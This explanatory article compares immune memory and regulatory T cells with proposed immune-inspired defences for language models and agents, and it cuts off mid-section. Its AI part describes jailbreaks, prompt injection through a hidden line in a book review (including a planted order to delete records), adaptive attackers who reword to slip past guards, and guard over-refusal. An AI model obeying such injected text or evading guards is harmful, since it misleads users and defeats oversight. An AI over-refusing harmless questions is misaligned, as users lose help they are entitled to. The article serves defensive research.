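# Immune-system analogies for AI robustness: could memory and regulatory feedback make models harder to trick?

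## What do immune memory and regulatory T cells do?

Immune-inspired AI defences are proposals for protecting machine-learning systems, especially large language models, from inputs designed to trick them. They borrow two features of the vertebrate immune system. The first is memory, which lets the body respond faster to a microbe that has infected it before. The second is regulation by regulatory T cells, or Tregs, which are white blood cells that suppress other immune cells and so limit attacks on the body's own tissue. In software, one set of components would store records of past attacks and compare new inputs with them, and a second set would keep the first from blocking harmless inputs.

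Whether that is a good plan depends partly on what immune memory and regulatory T cells do, and "remember and restrain" leaves out much of it.

### One infection, from first contact to memory

An influenza virus that reaches the lining of someone's throat first meets innate defences, which exist before any infection and work in much the same way against many microbes. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Mammals have both innate and adaptive defenses* places barriers such as skin, mucus and antimicrobial proteins in the first four hours. Inflammation, natural killer cells and cells that engulf microbes follow between 4 and 96 hours. These mechanisms react to molecular patterns that whole classes of microbes share.

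The adaptive response takes days. Its cells, called lymphocytes, are of two main types. B cells have descendants that release antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a target, while T cells kill infected cells or direct other immune cells. Each lymphocyte carries its own version of a receptor that binds a particular molecular fragment, called an antigen.

The genome is too small to hold a separate gene for every receptor. Instead, a developing lymphocyte joins a few gene segments, one from each of several families, and the joined segments code for its receptor. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025), a background paper by two members of the Nobel Committee, gives the human counts for T cells: 54 V and 61 J segments for one half of the receptor, and roughly 67 V, 2 D and 14 J segments for the other. If these combine freely, there are 54 × 61 = 3,294 versions of the first half and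 67 × 2 × 14 = 1,876 of the second, or about 6.2 million pairs. Random trimming and insertion of DNA letters at the joints raises the theoretical total above 10¹⁵. This process uses no information about the microbes the body will meet, which is why the body can respond to a virus that did not exist when the cell formed.

T cells recognise fragments of a virus's proteins, not the whole virus. Dendritic cells in the tissue take in the proteins, break them into fragments and display the fragments on their surface, as the Autoimmune Institute's *How Regulatory T Cells Keep The Body From Attacking Itself* describes. Immunologists call this antigen presentation, and the molecules that hold the fragments are MHC molecules. Helper T cells, which carry the surface protein CD4, bind fragments on one class of MHC. Killer T cells carry CD8 and bind fragments on another class, which infected cells display.

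Very few of the lymphocytes in a lymph node have a receptor that fits any fragment of this virus, and only those few divide. Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this mechanism, clonal selection, in 1957, when most immunologists thought that selection acted on antibodies, not cells. It also explains why antibodies take time to appear, since B cells must first divide and turn into plasma cells, which secrete antibodies, according to Macmillan's *Clonal selection also explains immunological memory*. Some of the descendants are effector cells, which act against the target at once. Others are memory cells, which can keep the response to that antigen fast for years and sometimes for life, according to Macmillan's *Immunological memory results in a secondary immune response*.

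B cells also improve on their original receptors, through a process called affinity maturation. In germinal centres, temporary structures inside lymph nodes, dividing B cells mutate their antibody genes at a high rate. Most of the mutations do nothing useful. But a cell whose receptor binds the antigen more tightly captures more of it, gets more help from T cells and leaves more descendants. After several rounds, the antibodies bind the antigen much more tightly than the early ones did. T cells don't go through this process and keep the receptor they had when they left the thymus, the organ where they mature.

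When the same virus returns, memory cells respond to a smaller dose and sooner. TeachMePhysiology, a medical teaching site, gives typical figures for antibodies:

| | First exposure | Second exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Responding cells | Naive B and T cells | Memory B and T cells |
| Delay before antibodies are detectable | 4–7 days | 1–3 days |
| Time to peak antibody level | 7–10 days | 3–5 days |
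| Tightness of antibody fit | Low | High |

In *Assessment of T-dependent and T-independent immune responses in cattle*, plasma cells peaked on day 7 after a first injection of a test antigen, and on days 3 to 5, at a higher level, after a booster. Antibodies rise less in people who are already well protected. *Non-cross-reactive epitopes dominate the humoral immune response to COVID-19 vaccination* included a comparison group with earlier exposure to influenza. A flu vaccine raised their matching memory B cells 8.3-fold by day 14, but their antibodies, already plentiful, rose only 1.7-fold.

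Immune memory consists partly of memory cells and partly of antibodies that remain in the blood, and the two interact. *The Magnitude of the Secondary B Cell Response* (Hoormann, Becza and colleagues, 2026) compared both in the same people after their first and second COVID-19 vaccinations. It found that existing antibodies shaped the response but the number of memory B cells did not, although immunologists have widely assumed that this number sets the size of the response. The store of memory cells also changes on re-exposure, when some memory B cells turn directly into antibody-secreting cells and others return to germinal centres for more mutation and selection. Memory of one strain can skew the response to related strains, an effect known as immune imprinting.

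### Layers of restraint

Because immune receptors are assembled at random, some will fit the body's own molecules. An immune attack on the body's own tissue is called autoimmunity. Tolerance is the immune system's learned lack of response to the body's own molecules and to harmless ones. In 1953, Peter Medawar and colleagues injected mouse foetuses with cells from a second strain of mice. After birth, the animals accepted skin grafts from that strain but rejected grafts from a third. Their immune systems had learned to treat what was present early in life as part of the body.

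Part of this learning takes place in the thymus, before a T cell has met any microbe. A young T cell there must encounter proteins that normally occur only in particular tissues, such as the pancreas. Mark Anderson, Christophe Benoist and Diane Mathis showed in 2002 that a gene named AIRE switches on the production of these proteins in certain thymus cells. T cells that bind them strongly die, and the others enter the bloodstream. Immunologists call the removal negative selection and the result central tolerance. People with a faulty AIRE gene develop a rare autoimmune disease that affects several glands.

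Some self-reactive T cells still escape deletion in the thymus. *Modes of Communication between T Cells and Relevance for Immune Responses* notes that T cells are fairly cross-reactive, meaning that one receptor can match many similar targets. A stricter test that deleted every cell that binds a self-antigen even weakly would therefore presumably also delete cells needed to fight some future infection.

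A T cell in circulation therefore needs two signals before it acts. The first is the match with an antigen. The second, called co-stimulation, comes when CD28, a protein on the T cell, binds to the protein CD80 or CD86 on the cell that presents the antigen. Dendritic cells carry more CD80 and CD86 after they detect microbes or damage, so the second signal provides some independent evidence of trouble. In 1987, Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz showed that T cells that receive only the first signal become unresponsive, a state called anergy. Ralph Steinman's group later produced tolerance deliberately by delivering an antigen to dendritic cells without co-stimulation. The same antigen can therefore lead to attack or tolerance, depending on the circumstances in which the T cell meets it.

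Activated T cells carry checkpoint molecules, receptors that damp their response. One of these, CTLA-4, moves to the cell's surface after activation and binds CD80 and CD86 more tightly than CD28 does, so less of the second signal gets through. *Immune checkpoint signaling and cancer immunotherapy* describes this competition and another checkpoint, PD-1, which inhibits a T cell when it binds a partner protein on a neighbouring cell. James Allison shared the 2018 Nobel Prize for showing that antibodies against CTLA-4 can release T cells to attack tumours. Patients who take such drugs often develop autoimmune side effects, which is good evidence that CTLA-4 restrains T cells in healthy tissue.

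Tregs restrain other immune cells from outside, in the tissues and lymph nodes. Together with the other mechanisms that act after the thymus, they make up peripheral tolerance. Many Tregs form in the thymus from T cells that recognise the body's own molecules. Contact with one of these molecules would set off inflammatory signals in an ordinary T cell, but it sets off suppressive signals in a Treg because the gene FOXP3 has rewired the cell in a way that "inverts function" (Liston, 2025, *An education in tolerance*). Other Tregs form outside the thymus, when ordinary T cells meet foreign antigens under particular conditions and convert. *The history and promise of Treg cells* (Benoist, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) credits these Tregs with the body's peaceful coexistence with food and gut microbes. The body therefore acquires tolerance of harmless foreign substances and microbes through exposure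 to them, and the thymus alone could not supply it.

### How Tregs suppress other cells

Tregs hold back effector cells in several overlapping ways. They release inhibitory cytokines (mainly IL-10, IL-35 and TGF-β), signalling proteins that damp the activity of nearby cells. They take up IL-2, a growth factor that other T cells need in order to multiply. They also carry CTLA-4 all the time, whereas ordinary T cells put it on their surface mainly after activation.

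CTLA-4 lets a Treg do more than compete for CD80 and CD86. The Treg can pull these molecules off a presenting cell, swallow them and break them down, which leaves that cell less able to activate any T cell that arrives later. *The CTLA-4 Pathway in Human Disease* reviews experiments in which suppression was highly effective when there were few presenting cells, or little CD80 and CD86 on them, but progressively failed as these amounts rose. This may be how the response to a real infection overcomes suppression, because dendritic cells that have detected a virus carry more CD80 and CD86 than nearby Tregs can remove, while a stray reaction to the body's own tissue involves little of either.

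Immunologists disagree about how Tregs use IL-2 against other cells, though it is much less controversial that Tregs depend on IL-2 themselves. Benoist and colleagues call the removal of IL-2 perhaps the most important mechanism of all. An earlier perspective, *Foxp3+ T Regulatory Cells*, argues against this. The laboratory behind it had found that Tregs stop other T cells from producing IL-2, which leaves less for removal (the "IL-2 sink") to explain. The perspective also points out that the high-affinity IL-2 receptor has three parts. Tregs carry something like 50,000 copies of one part, CD25, but probably at least ten times fewer of the other two, so they may have far fewer complete receptors than the CD25 count suggests.

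*Advances in IL-2–based cancer immunotherapy* explains that Tregs produce no IL-2, because FOXP3 represses the gene for it, and depend on what activated effector T cells release. If a few T cells in a lymph node start to react to a self-antigen, they release IL-2. Nearby Tregs absorb it, multiply and become more suppressive. The reacting cells then get less IL-2 and less of the second signal, so their numbers fall. With fewer of them releasing IL-2, the support for extra Tregs falls too. Engineers call this negative feedback, because a rise in activity sets off a process that lowers it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

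*A local regulatory T cell feedback circuit maintains immune homeostasis* (2021) reports this loop at work in undisturbed tissue. Detailed imaging of lymph nodes showed self-activated T cells producing IL-2 inside small pockets of Tregs. The T cells multiplied briefly and then died off quickly, which the paper calls pruning. In simulations and experiments, control broke down past a certain point rather than weakening in proportion to modest reductions in Treg density or strength, and self-activated T cells escaped. Researchers use mathematical models of Tregs to try to locate that point.

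A second loop limits the Tregs themselves. They too need some CD28 signal to multiply, and they reduce that signal when they strip CD80 and CD86 from dendritic cells. In experiments on mouse tumours, a drug that blocked CTLA-4 interrupted this loop and made the Tregs multiply excessively.

Benoist and colleagues report that, in laboratory dishes, a Treg can suppress neighbouring T cells that recognise a different antigen. In living animals, Tregs work much better when they recognise a specific antigen of their own. Tregs adjust immune responses rather than simply switching them off, and they permit a response when the body needs one. *Regulatory T Cell (Treg)* compares them to a rheostat, which turns a current up or down. A subset of Tregs controls affinity maturation in the germinal centres, and others help injured muscle heal even where inflammation is already under control. Tregs can also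 do harm by restraining immune responses, as when tumours recruit them for protection.

### The mice and patients behind the 2025 Nobel Prize

The idea that some T cells suppress immune responses had a bad reputation for years. In the 1970s immunologists reported "suppressor T cells" and attributed the suppression to a stretch of mouse DNA called I-J. In 1983 gene sequencing showed that I-J did not exist, and most of the field abandoned the idea. Meanwhile, experiments establishing negative selection in the thymus seemed to explain tolerance without suppressor cells.

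In 1969, Yasuaki Nishizuka and Teruyo Sakakura removed the thymus from mice three days after birth. The mice developed autoimmune disease of the ovaries, stomach and thyroid, even though having fewer T cells should have weakened their immune systems. Shimon Sakaguchi, who joined Nishizuka's laboratory, found in the early 1980s that T cells from healthy mice could prevent the disease. He then spent more than a decade looking for the particular cells that prevented it.

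In 1995, Sakaguchi's team reported that the protective cells carried both CD4 and CD25, which appears on about 10% of CD4 T cells, according to *From chaos to control*. The researchers took T cells from normal mice, removed the ones with CD25 and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease of the thyroid, stomach, adrenal glands, joints and the insulin-producing tissue of the pancreas. When the team gave the missing cells back soon enough, the mice stayed healthy. Because the harmful cells came from healthy mice, something in those mice must have been keeping them in check.

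Many immunologists still wanted a marker more specific than CD25, which activated effector cells also carry at lower levels. That marker came from a different line of research. In the 1940s, researchers at a laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, noticed a strain of sick mice, which they named scurfy. The males had flaky skin and an enlarged spleen and lymph glands, and they lived only a few weeks, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025). Their own T cells were destroying their organs. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell, at the biotechnology company Celltech Chiroscience, searched for the mutation on the X chromosome, which has about 170 million DNA letters. They narrowed the search to 500,000 letters and about 20 genes, and in the last gene they checked, they found two extra letters that cut the protein short. They named the gene Foxp3. Adding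 a working copy rescued male scurfy mice, which established that the mutation was the cause.

People have the same gene, written in capitals as FOXP3. In 2001, Brunkow, Ramsdell and their collaborators showed that mutations in it cause a rare inherited disease called IPEX. The disease affects young boys, whose immune systems attack several organs at once, and it is fatal without a stem cell transplant from a donor. In 2003, three groups, led by Sakaguchi, Ramsdell and Alexander Rudensky, linked Foxp3 to the cells with CD25, which scurfy mice lacked. Transferring Foxp3 into ordinary CD4 T cells gave them regulatory properties, and Rudensky's group corrected much of the disease in scurfy mice by giving them Tregs from healthy mice.

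Later work complicates the view that FOXP3 is a master switch. Benoist and colleagues describe Treg-like cells that develop without it, and experiments in which suddenly removing the FoxP3 protein had surprisingly little effect on established Tregs. The evidence that the body needs Tregs themselves looks much stronger, and that need continues after infancy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Excess generation and activation of naturally arising memory-phenotype CD4+ T lymphocytes*, used mice whose Tregs can be destroyed on demand with a toxin. Without Tregs, other CD4 T cells spontaneously began to multiply and turn into inflammatory effector cells.

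### Attacks and guards in AI

An AI defence can also fail in two ways, by letting an attack through or by blocking something harmless. To see how researchers' terms for this fit together, suppose that a public library runs a chatbot and an image classifier that sorts books by their covers. The developers have trained the chatbot to refuse only one thing, giving away the endings of detective novels.

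An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, faint changes to the pixels of a cover photograph might make the classifier file a detective novel under cookery. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, such as wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. If the chatbot summarises an online book review containing a hidden line that tells it to recommend one particular author, the reader can get a corrupted answer without having done anything wrong.

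A guard is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs or outputs for attacks. Researchers judge it by at least two numbers, the attack success rate and the false alarm rate. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. If 30 of 200 attempts extract an ending, the rate is 15%. A false alarm is a harmless input that the guard flags as an attack, such as a question about how crime writers build suspense. If the model itself refuses such a question because it resembles a forbidden one, this is called over-refusal. Even a low false alarm rate matters, because harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks. If the library gets 10,000 ordinary questions and 20 attacks in a month, a guard that catches every attack and flags 1% of the ordinary questions will raise 100 false alarms and 20 correct ones.

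Both numbers also depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get around it. For example, an attacker who finds that the guard reacts to the word "murderer" might ask whom the detective arrests at the end. A fixed list of old attacks does not adapt in this way, so a low attack success rate against it is weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps trying.

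## Who proposes to build AI defences like an immune system, and what do they claim?

Four detailed proposals for immune-inspired AI defence appeared between September 2025 and July 2026. One comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, and another from a group called Novo Ordo for AI. Bogdan Banu wrote a third and its accompanying software. Reis and La Cava published the fourth in the journal *Patterns*.

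Writers who propose immune-like AI defences make claims of quite different strength. At the weakest, a writer compares a guard with a T cell only to help readers picture it, and could drop the comparison without changing anything else. A stronger claim is that immunology is a source of design ideas. Immune systems have had to balance missed infections against attacks on healthy tissue, so their solutions may be worth copying, but researchers still have to show that each copied part works in software. The strongest claim is that immune systems and AI systems share mathematics, so a result proved about one also holds for the other. This needs much more evidence, because the assumptions behind the result must be true of both.

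### Ten principles, and some arithmetic for one of them

Reis and La Cava draw ten design principles from immunology and cybersecurity, which is a claim of the middle kind. One principle is adaptive coevolution, in which a defence keeps changing as attacks change. Another is negative selection, which here means removing detectors so sensitive that they would react to harmless inputs. A third, strategic diversity, is that developers should audit a model with methods other than those they used to align it (train it to behave as they intend). Attack success and false alarm rates can be measured only once someone builds a system on these principles.

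Strategic diversity is the easiest of these to quantify. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, calculates the failure rate when one component acts and a second must approve. Suppose the library's chatbot and a checker each fail on 10% of inputs. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. If each has failure rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, where the checker adds nothing.

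A checker that shares the chatbot's training data probably tends to fail on the same inputs. Banu points to a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 programs that different people had written independently from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An audit that reuses the alignment method also risks failing where that method fails.

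### Safety through coevolution

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their whole plan in *R2AI* on coevolution. The name stands for Resistant and Resilient AI, where resistance is the capacity to withstand known threats and resilience is the capacity to recover from unforeseen ones and adapt to them. Organisms build immunity through repeated exposure to microbes, and Sun and colleagues want AI systems to acquire safety in a similar way, an approach they call "safe-by-coevolution".

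Suppose someone sends the library's chatbot a new kind of jailbreak. The message first reaches the fast safe model, a light filter that combines fixed rules with detectors for particular threats. The fast model passes difficult cases to the slow safe model, a large model that reasons about the answer's safety while writing it. The answer then goes back through the fast model, which can still block it.

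A simulator called a "safety wind tunnel" runs alongside these. It contains an attacker, which is a model that generates new attacks, and a verifier, which judges whether the chatbot's response broke the safety rules. Every attack, response and verdict is saved as training material. The attacker also draws on attacks from real users, which keeps the simulation close to what people try. The fast model gets a patch as soon as someone finds a weakness, while the slow model learns gradually through methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Sun and colleagues describe the pair as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader plans around the follower's best response. The slow model leads, and the fast model treats everything else as fixed and responds to the current threat.

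Sun and colleagues liken the slow model to immune memory, because it retains past failures and uses them to prevent later ones. The likeness is loose, because a memory cell carries a receptor for a particular antigen, whereas the slow model spreads what it has learned across its weights, where nobody can easily find one memory and delete it. The proposal also has no counterpart to Tregs, since no component has the job of holding the defence back. Sun and colleagues want the slow model to perform its ordinary tasks well, but the verifier looks for unsafe responses, not for harmless requests that the system blocked.

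The paper also contains a proof of lasting safety. Let A_t be the AI system at step t, and let M be the set of conditions under which it counts as safe. The first hypothesis is that developers can build some starting system that lies in M. The second is that there is a mechanism C that turns any safe system into a safe successor:

if A_t ∈ M, then A_{t+1} = C(A_t) ∈ M.

By induction, every later system is safe. The induction is correct, but the second hypothesis includes nearly everything a sceptic would dispute. A mechanism that changes nothing also satisfies that hypothesis, since the formula doesn't require the successor to be more capable.

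Sun and colleagues don't expect the hypothesis to hold without interruption either. They write that AI systems will inevitably meet risks beyond their safeguards, so they add a reset-and-recover step. When the system crosses a red line, it halts. Its developers then use trusted earlier versions of its parts to diagnose the failure, redefine what counts as safe and restart from a newly verified checkpoint. This works only for failures that someone can undo. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, but that even one irreversible catastrophe with an advanced AI system would be unacceptable.

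R2AI is a position paper and includes no experiments on its proposed framework. It reproduces benchmark scores on which leading models do better at capability than at safety. Those scores support its criticism of existing methods, but they are not evidence that the framework would work.

### Vaccines and a simulated thymus

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, concentrate on agents, which are AI systems that use tools, keep memories between tasks and often work with other agents. An attacker can corrupt such a system long after its training has ended, for example by planting false records in its memory. The authors therefore want defences inside the agent's reasoning loop as well as around its edge. In their comparison, alignment training supplies a constitution and the immune system supplies the police. They arrange it in six layers:

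| Layer | Counterpart in the body | Job in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| L0: hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair enzymes | Proves the agent's identity and that nobody has altered its software |
| L1: barrier immunity | Skin, mucosa, blood–brain barrier | Isolates risky operations before the model reasons about them |
| L2: innate cognitive defence | Macrophages, natural killer cells | Applies fixed rules and compares behaviour with a normal baseline |
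| L3: adaptive tool defence | T cells, B cells, antibodies | Produces "vaccines" against unfamiliar attacks |
| L4: ecological governance | Surveillance between cells | Audits messages and trust between agents |
| L5: collective immunity | Memory cells, spread of vaccines | Shares vaccines among agents |

Some of these pairings fit better than others. L1 works much like skin, since it keeps things out without identifying them. But L5 resembles a vaccination campaign more than immune memory, because a person's memory cells protect only that person.

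A vaccine in this scheme is a stored countermeasure to a particular kind of attack. Some vaccines are rules, such as a list of the tools that an agent may use. People can read these rules and reverse them. Other vaccines act on the numbers inside the model. To make a steering vector, s, developers compare the model's internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless ones. While the model runs, the system adds the vector at a chosen layer,

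h ← h + αs,

where h is the activity at that layer and α sets the strength of the push.

Another method, LoRA, adds a small correction to one of the model's weight matrices. The correction is ΔW = BA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × d matrix, and r is much smaller than d. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix contains about 16.8 million. An operator can store many such corrections and load or remove one without restarting the system.

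Shen and colleagues' "vaccines" are closer to an injection of antibodies than to a biological vaccine, because they deliver a finished response. A biological vaccine contains a harmless version or piece of a microbe, and the body develops its own response to it.

New vaccines come out of a loop. One component audits the agent's behaviour, groups the failures that matter for security and proposes small defensive changes. A second component tests the proposals, and a third turns the survivors into code or weight changes and sends them to other agents. The test takes place in what the authors call a thymus simulator, which holds a collection of harmless agent behaviours and counts how many of them a candidate vaccine β would block:

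autoimmunity rate(β) = harmless behaviours that β blocks ÷ all harmless behaviours in the test.

The system accepts the vaccine only if this rate is below a threshold, typically 1% to 5%, and the agent's reasoning stays about as consistent with its goal as before. A candidate that blocks 30 of 2,000 harmless behaviours has a rate of 1.5%, so it fails if the threshold is 1% and passes if it is 5%. For the library, with its 10,000 ordinary questions a month, a 1% threshold would allow almost 100 false alarms a month and a 5% threshold almost 500. When the system combines several LoRA vaccines, their joint rate must also stay below the threshold. Otherwise, twenty vaccines that each block a different 0.5% of harmless behaviours could all be accepted and together block 10%.

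This is true negative selection, and it's sensible to build. Stratosphere IPS uses a similar check in Slips, its network-defence software, where a language model proposes text patterns one at a time and the program rejects those that match harmless data too broadly. How well this works depends on the harmless examples. In the thymus, AIRE switches on proteins from distant tissues, but a simulator has only the examples its developers collected and those the agent has encountered since. Shen and colleagues let the collection grow as the agent works, which is a little like how the body comes to tolerate food.

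The thymus simulator also acts before release. Afterwards, the system monitors whether a vaccine still stops attacks, and old vaccines expire, but no component acts like a Treg to restrain an overactive vaccine. The authors recognise that if the threshold is too low, the simulator will reject useful vaccines, and if it's too high, the agent may be paralysed by its own defences. They have no formal method for choosing the threshold.

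Shen and colleagues conclude that their system is "not merely a metaphor", but in their limitations they call it a conceptual framework and say they have not run large-scale experiments on the autoimmunity rate, the speed of response or the time before attacks escape a vaccine. It therefore belongs with the design ideas, though it is more specific than most because its formulas define what an experimenter would need to count. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) went further in *AgentAntibody*. They built a system that stores "antibodies" against prompt injection, and the cumulative success rate of attacks on it fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80.

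### Provenance labels and damped confidence

Banu's software framework, Operon, draws mainly on five parts of cell biology, including immunity. Its counterpart to an MHC molecule is a provenance label on every message. The label records whether the message came from the user, a tool, the agent itself or retrieved material such as a web page. A trust gate corresponds to the T cell. Before the agent does anything with serious consequences, such as deleting a file, the gate checks the label against the minimum trust level for that action.

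Suppose the hidden line in the online book review is reworded as an order from the head librarian to delete the loan records. Operon still labels the review as retrieved material, because it arrived that way, and the gate blocks the deletion. Banu proves more generally that rewording a message changes neither its label nor the gate's decision, assuming that the label depends only on the channel through which the message arrived, that the gate's decision depends only on the label, and that an attacker can change the message's content but not its channel.

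That guarantee is real but narrow, as Banu makes clear. The hidden line in the original example only tried to make the chatbot recommend a particular author. A recommendation requires no privileged action, so no gate blocks it, and the hidden text can still influence the answer. An attacker who takes control of a trusted tool also gains its label.

The guarantee depends little on immunology. A T cell binds to a fragment of the content, whereas Banu's gate is designed to ignore content. The two classes of MHC molecule do give some information about where a fragment came from, so they match provenance labels better than the T cell matches the gate. Even so, a security engineer could derive the same theorem from ordinary information-flow rules.

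Operon's counterpart to Tregs is "confidence dampening", which lowers confidence in retrieved material when it conflicts with the output of a tool. If a web page gives the library's closing time as 9 p.m. and the library's own timetable gives 6 p.m., the chatbot would put less weight on the web page. That seems reasonable, but a closer counterpart to a Treg would restrain a guard that blocks too much. Banu's mechanism is another defence against suspicious inputs and does nothing to reduce false alarms.

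The mismatch comes partly from vocabulary. Banu uses "autoimmunity" for a chain of agents that build on one another's invented facts, while Shen and colleagues use it for the blocking of harmless actions. Banu also uses "negative selection" to mean training an agent on known prompt injections and penalising it for obeying them, which differs from the process in the thymus. Comparing these proposals therefore requires looking at what each component would do rather than at its biological name.

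Banu gives no formula for how far confidence should fall. The software's surveillance package has parts named after MHC display, T cells, the thymus and immune memory, but none after Tregs. The closest it comes to immune restraint is a rule modelled on co-stimulation. The monitor flags an agent only when its behaviour departs from a learned baseline and a second sign of trouble appears, such as a repeated anomaly, a failed test question or a warning from a human operator.

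### How Operon performed

In simulations, the two-signal monitor caught every compromised agent and had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The simulated agents were sets of statistics such as response time, vocabulary and confidence. Banu produced the compromised ones by shifting those statistics, which is exactly the kind of change the monitor is designed to detect.

It did much worse with a real language model. Banu (2026), in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?*, gave it ten normal answers from Gemma 4 27B as a baseline, then tested it on five ordinary and five manipulative prompts, three times each. It caught 20% of the manipulative ones and raised no false alarms. The manipulative prompts pushed the model towards odd formats, such as text in capitals, and were not serious jailbreaks. Finding no false alarms in only 15 harmless trials is compatible with a true rate as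 high as 18%, even if the trials were independent.

Banu says the catch rate is low because the monitor is meant for long observation, and an anomaly can't repeat within a single prompt. That is a fair account of the design, but a jailbreak may need only one prompt. The drop from 100% in simulation to 20% with a real model is a good reason to treat simulated results in this field with caution.

Unlike the other proposals, the same benchmark study tests whether a biological design does better than simple code. Banu compared three other features of Operon, none of them immune, with simpler alternatives. One feature, modelled on how cells ration energy, reserves resources for important jobs when supplies run low. Under bursts of demand it served every critical operation, while a plain counter served 39.8% of them. But the plain counter had no way to tell critical operations from others, and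 a version of the biological design without its most elaborate component also served every critical operation. The benefit came from the rule that gives critical operations priority, which an engineer could write without knowing any biology.

Another feature imitates bacteria that act together once a chemical signal has built up. Simulated agents pooled their suspicions, older suspicions faded, and an alarm sounded when the total crossed a threshold. With 40% of the agents compromised, this method detected between 71% and 87% of the trouble without false alarms. Agents that raised the alarm individually caught nearly all of it, but also raised false alarms in 5% to 18% of the time steps when nothing was wrong. Majority voting caught almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the compromised agents never made up a majority. Biology suggested a useful rule in both cases, but the comparisons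 would be more informative if the simple alternatives had been the best an engineer could write.

### Claims of shared mathematics

Banu does offer some mathematics that covers both cells and software. A polynomial functor describes a system by the outputs it can show and, for each output, the inputs it can accept next:

P(y) = Σ y^(I_o), with one term for each output o and I_o as the set of inputs that it allows.

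A program that either shows "Confirm?" and accepts two replies, or shows "Done" and accepts one, has the polynomial y² + y. A gene with one state that responds to two signals and another that responds to one would have the same polynomial. Banu presents this as a common language for describing interfaces, not as proof that genes and agents behave alike. Two systems can have the same polynomial even if one is easy to fool and the other isn't.

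Shen and colleagues borrow their mathematics from the study of epidemics. Their equations track the susceptible (S), infected (I), recovered (R) and vaccinated (V) members of a group of agents:

dS/dt = −βSI + γR − δVS
dI/dt = βSI − σI
dR/dt = σI − γR
dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

Here β is the rate at which an attack spreads, σ is the rate of recovery, γ is the rate at which recovered agents lose resistance, and δ is the effectiveness of vaccines. The term ηH represents new vaccines the system generates, and ω is the rate at which protection wears off.

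The four right-hand sides should add up to zero if the number of agents stays the same, but they mistakenly add up to ηH − ωV. The equations add newly vaccinated agents without removing them from another group, and they drop agents whose protection wears off instead of making them susceptible again. Moving agents between S and V in both cases would easily fix this. But an epidemic model can describe rumours or computer worms as well as influenza, so even a corrected version would show little about whether an agent's defences resemble immune cells.

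People also make the comparison on internet forums. One contributor likens the immune system to software that experienced engineers have hardened against attack, and the refusal training of language models to the work of a less experienced team. This is quite a helpful illustration because it draws attention to how long evolution has been testing the immune system. Another forum version makes the strongest kind of claim, that the parallel is structural, not metaphorical. To support that, someone would have to identify an equation or constraint that both systems obey, then use it to predict something about AI models that engineers didn't already know.

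## Is fooling an immune cell mathematically like fooling a neural network?

Mathematically, fooling a T cell is much like fooling an image classifier with one common attack. In *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making*, Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019) applied a standard method for computing adversarial examples to equations that describe how a T cell decides whether to respond. The method led them to antagonism, an effect immunologists had already seen in experiments, in which weak antigens stop a T cell from responding to a strong one. None of the four proposals for immune-inspired defences has a mathematical link as specific as this.

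### How a T cell judges an antigen

A T cell's receptor binds many of the body's own antigens as well as foreign ones, but the body's own soon fall off. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (Bourassa, Achar and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of measurements and concludes that the best predictor of a response is how long the antigen stays bound, written τ in the equations. Foreign antigens typically stay bound only 10 to 100 times longer than some of the body's own, and the body's own can be up to 100,000 times more numerous.

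T cells probably magnify differences in binding time through kinetic proofreading. Once an antigen binds, the receptor goes through a series of chemical steps, and it starts over if the antigen falls off. When L antigens each bind for a time τ, the number of receptors that complete N steps is roughly proportional to Lτ^N. With four steps, a foreign antigen that binds ten times longer than one of the body's own produces 10,000 times as much signal. But that isn't enough, because 100,000 of the body's own antigens would together still produce ten times the signal of one foreign antigen.

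Adaptive proofreading adds inhibition. Receptors that reach an earlier step, m, reduce the activity of an enzyme that all the receptors need for their last step. The strength of this inhibition is roughly proportional to Lτ^m, so the cell's output is a ratio:

T = ΣLτ^N ÷ ΣLτ^m, with one term in each sum for every kind of antigen.

If only one kind of antigen is present, L cancels and T = τ^(N−m). T then depends on how long the antigen binds, regardless of the number of copies, and the cell can respond when T exceeds a threshold. Rademaker and colleagues chose N = 4 and m = 2 because these values best reproduced the shape of experimental curves.

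Bourassa and colleagues also describe direct evidence for the inhibition. Researchers disabled six of the receptor's ten signalling segments in mouse T cells. The altered cells responded more strongly than normal ones but were much worse at telling strong antigens from weak ones. They also failed to recruit SHP-1, an enzyme that many researchers think carries the inhibitory signal.

### Weak antigens can silence a strong one

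The number of copies cancels only when every antigen has the same binding time. If a T cell should respond to antigens that bind for more than 4 seconds, its threshold is 4² = 16. Ten antigens with τ = 10 give 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100, and the cell responds. Ninety more antigens with τ = 3, which could never activate the cell by themselves, add 7,290 to the top of the fraction and 810 to the bottom, so the output falls to about 59. Ninety antigens with τ = 1 would instead add only 90 to each, lowering the output to about 92.

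Weak antigens have this effect because inhibition requires fewer proofreading steps than activation, so an antigen that falls off quickly contributes relatively more to inhibition. Silencing the cell completely would take 1,334 antigens with τ = 3, or more than 5,600 with τ = 1.

The simplest version of the model has N = 1 and m = 0, and its output is just the average binding time. It behaves very differently:

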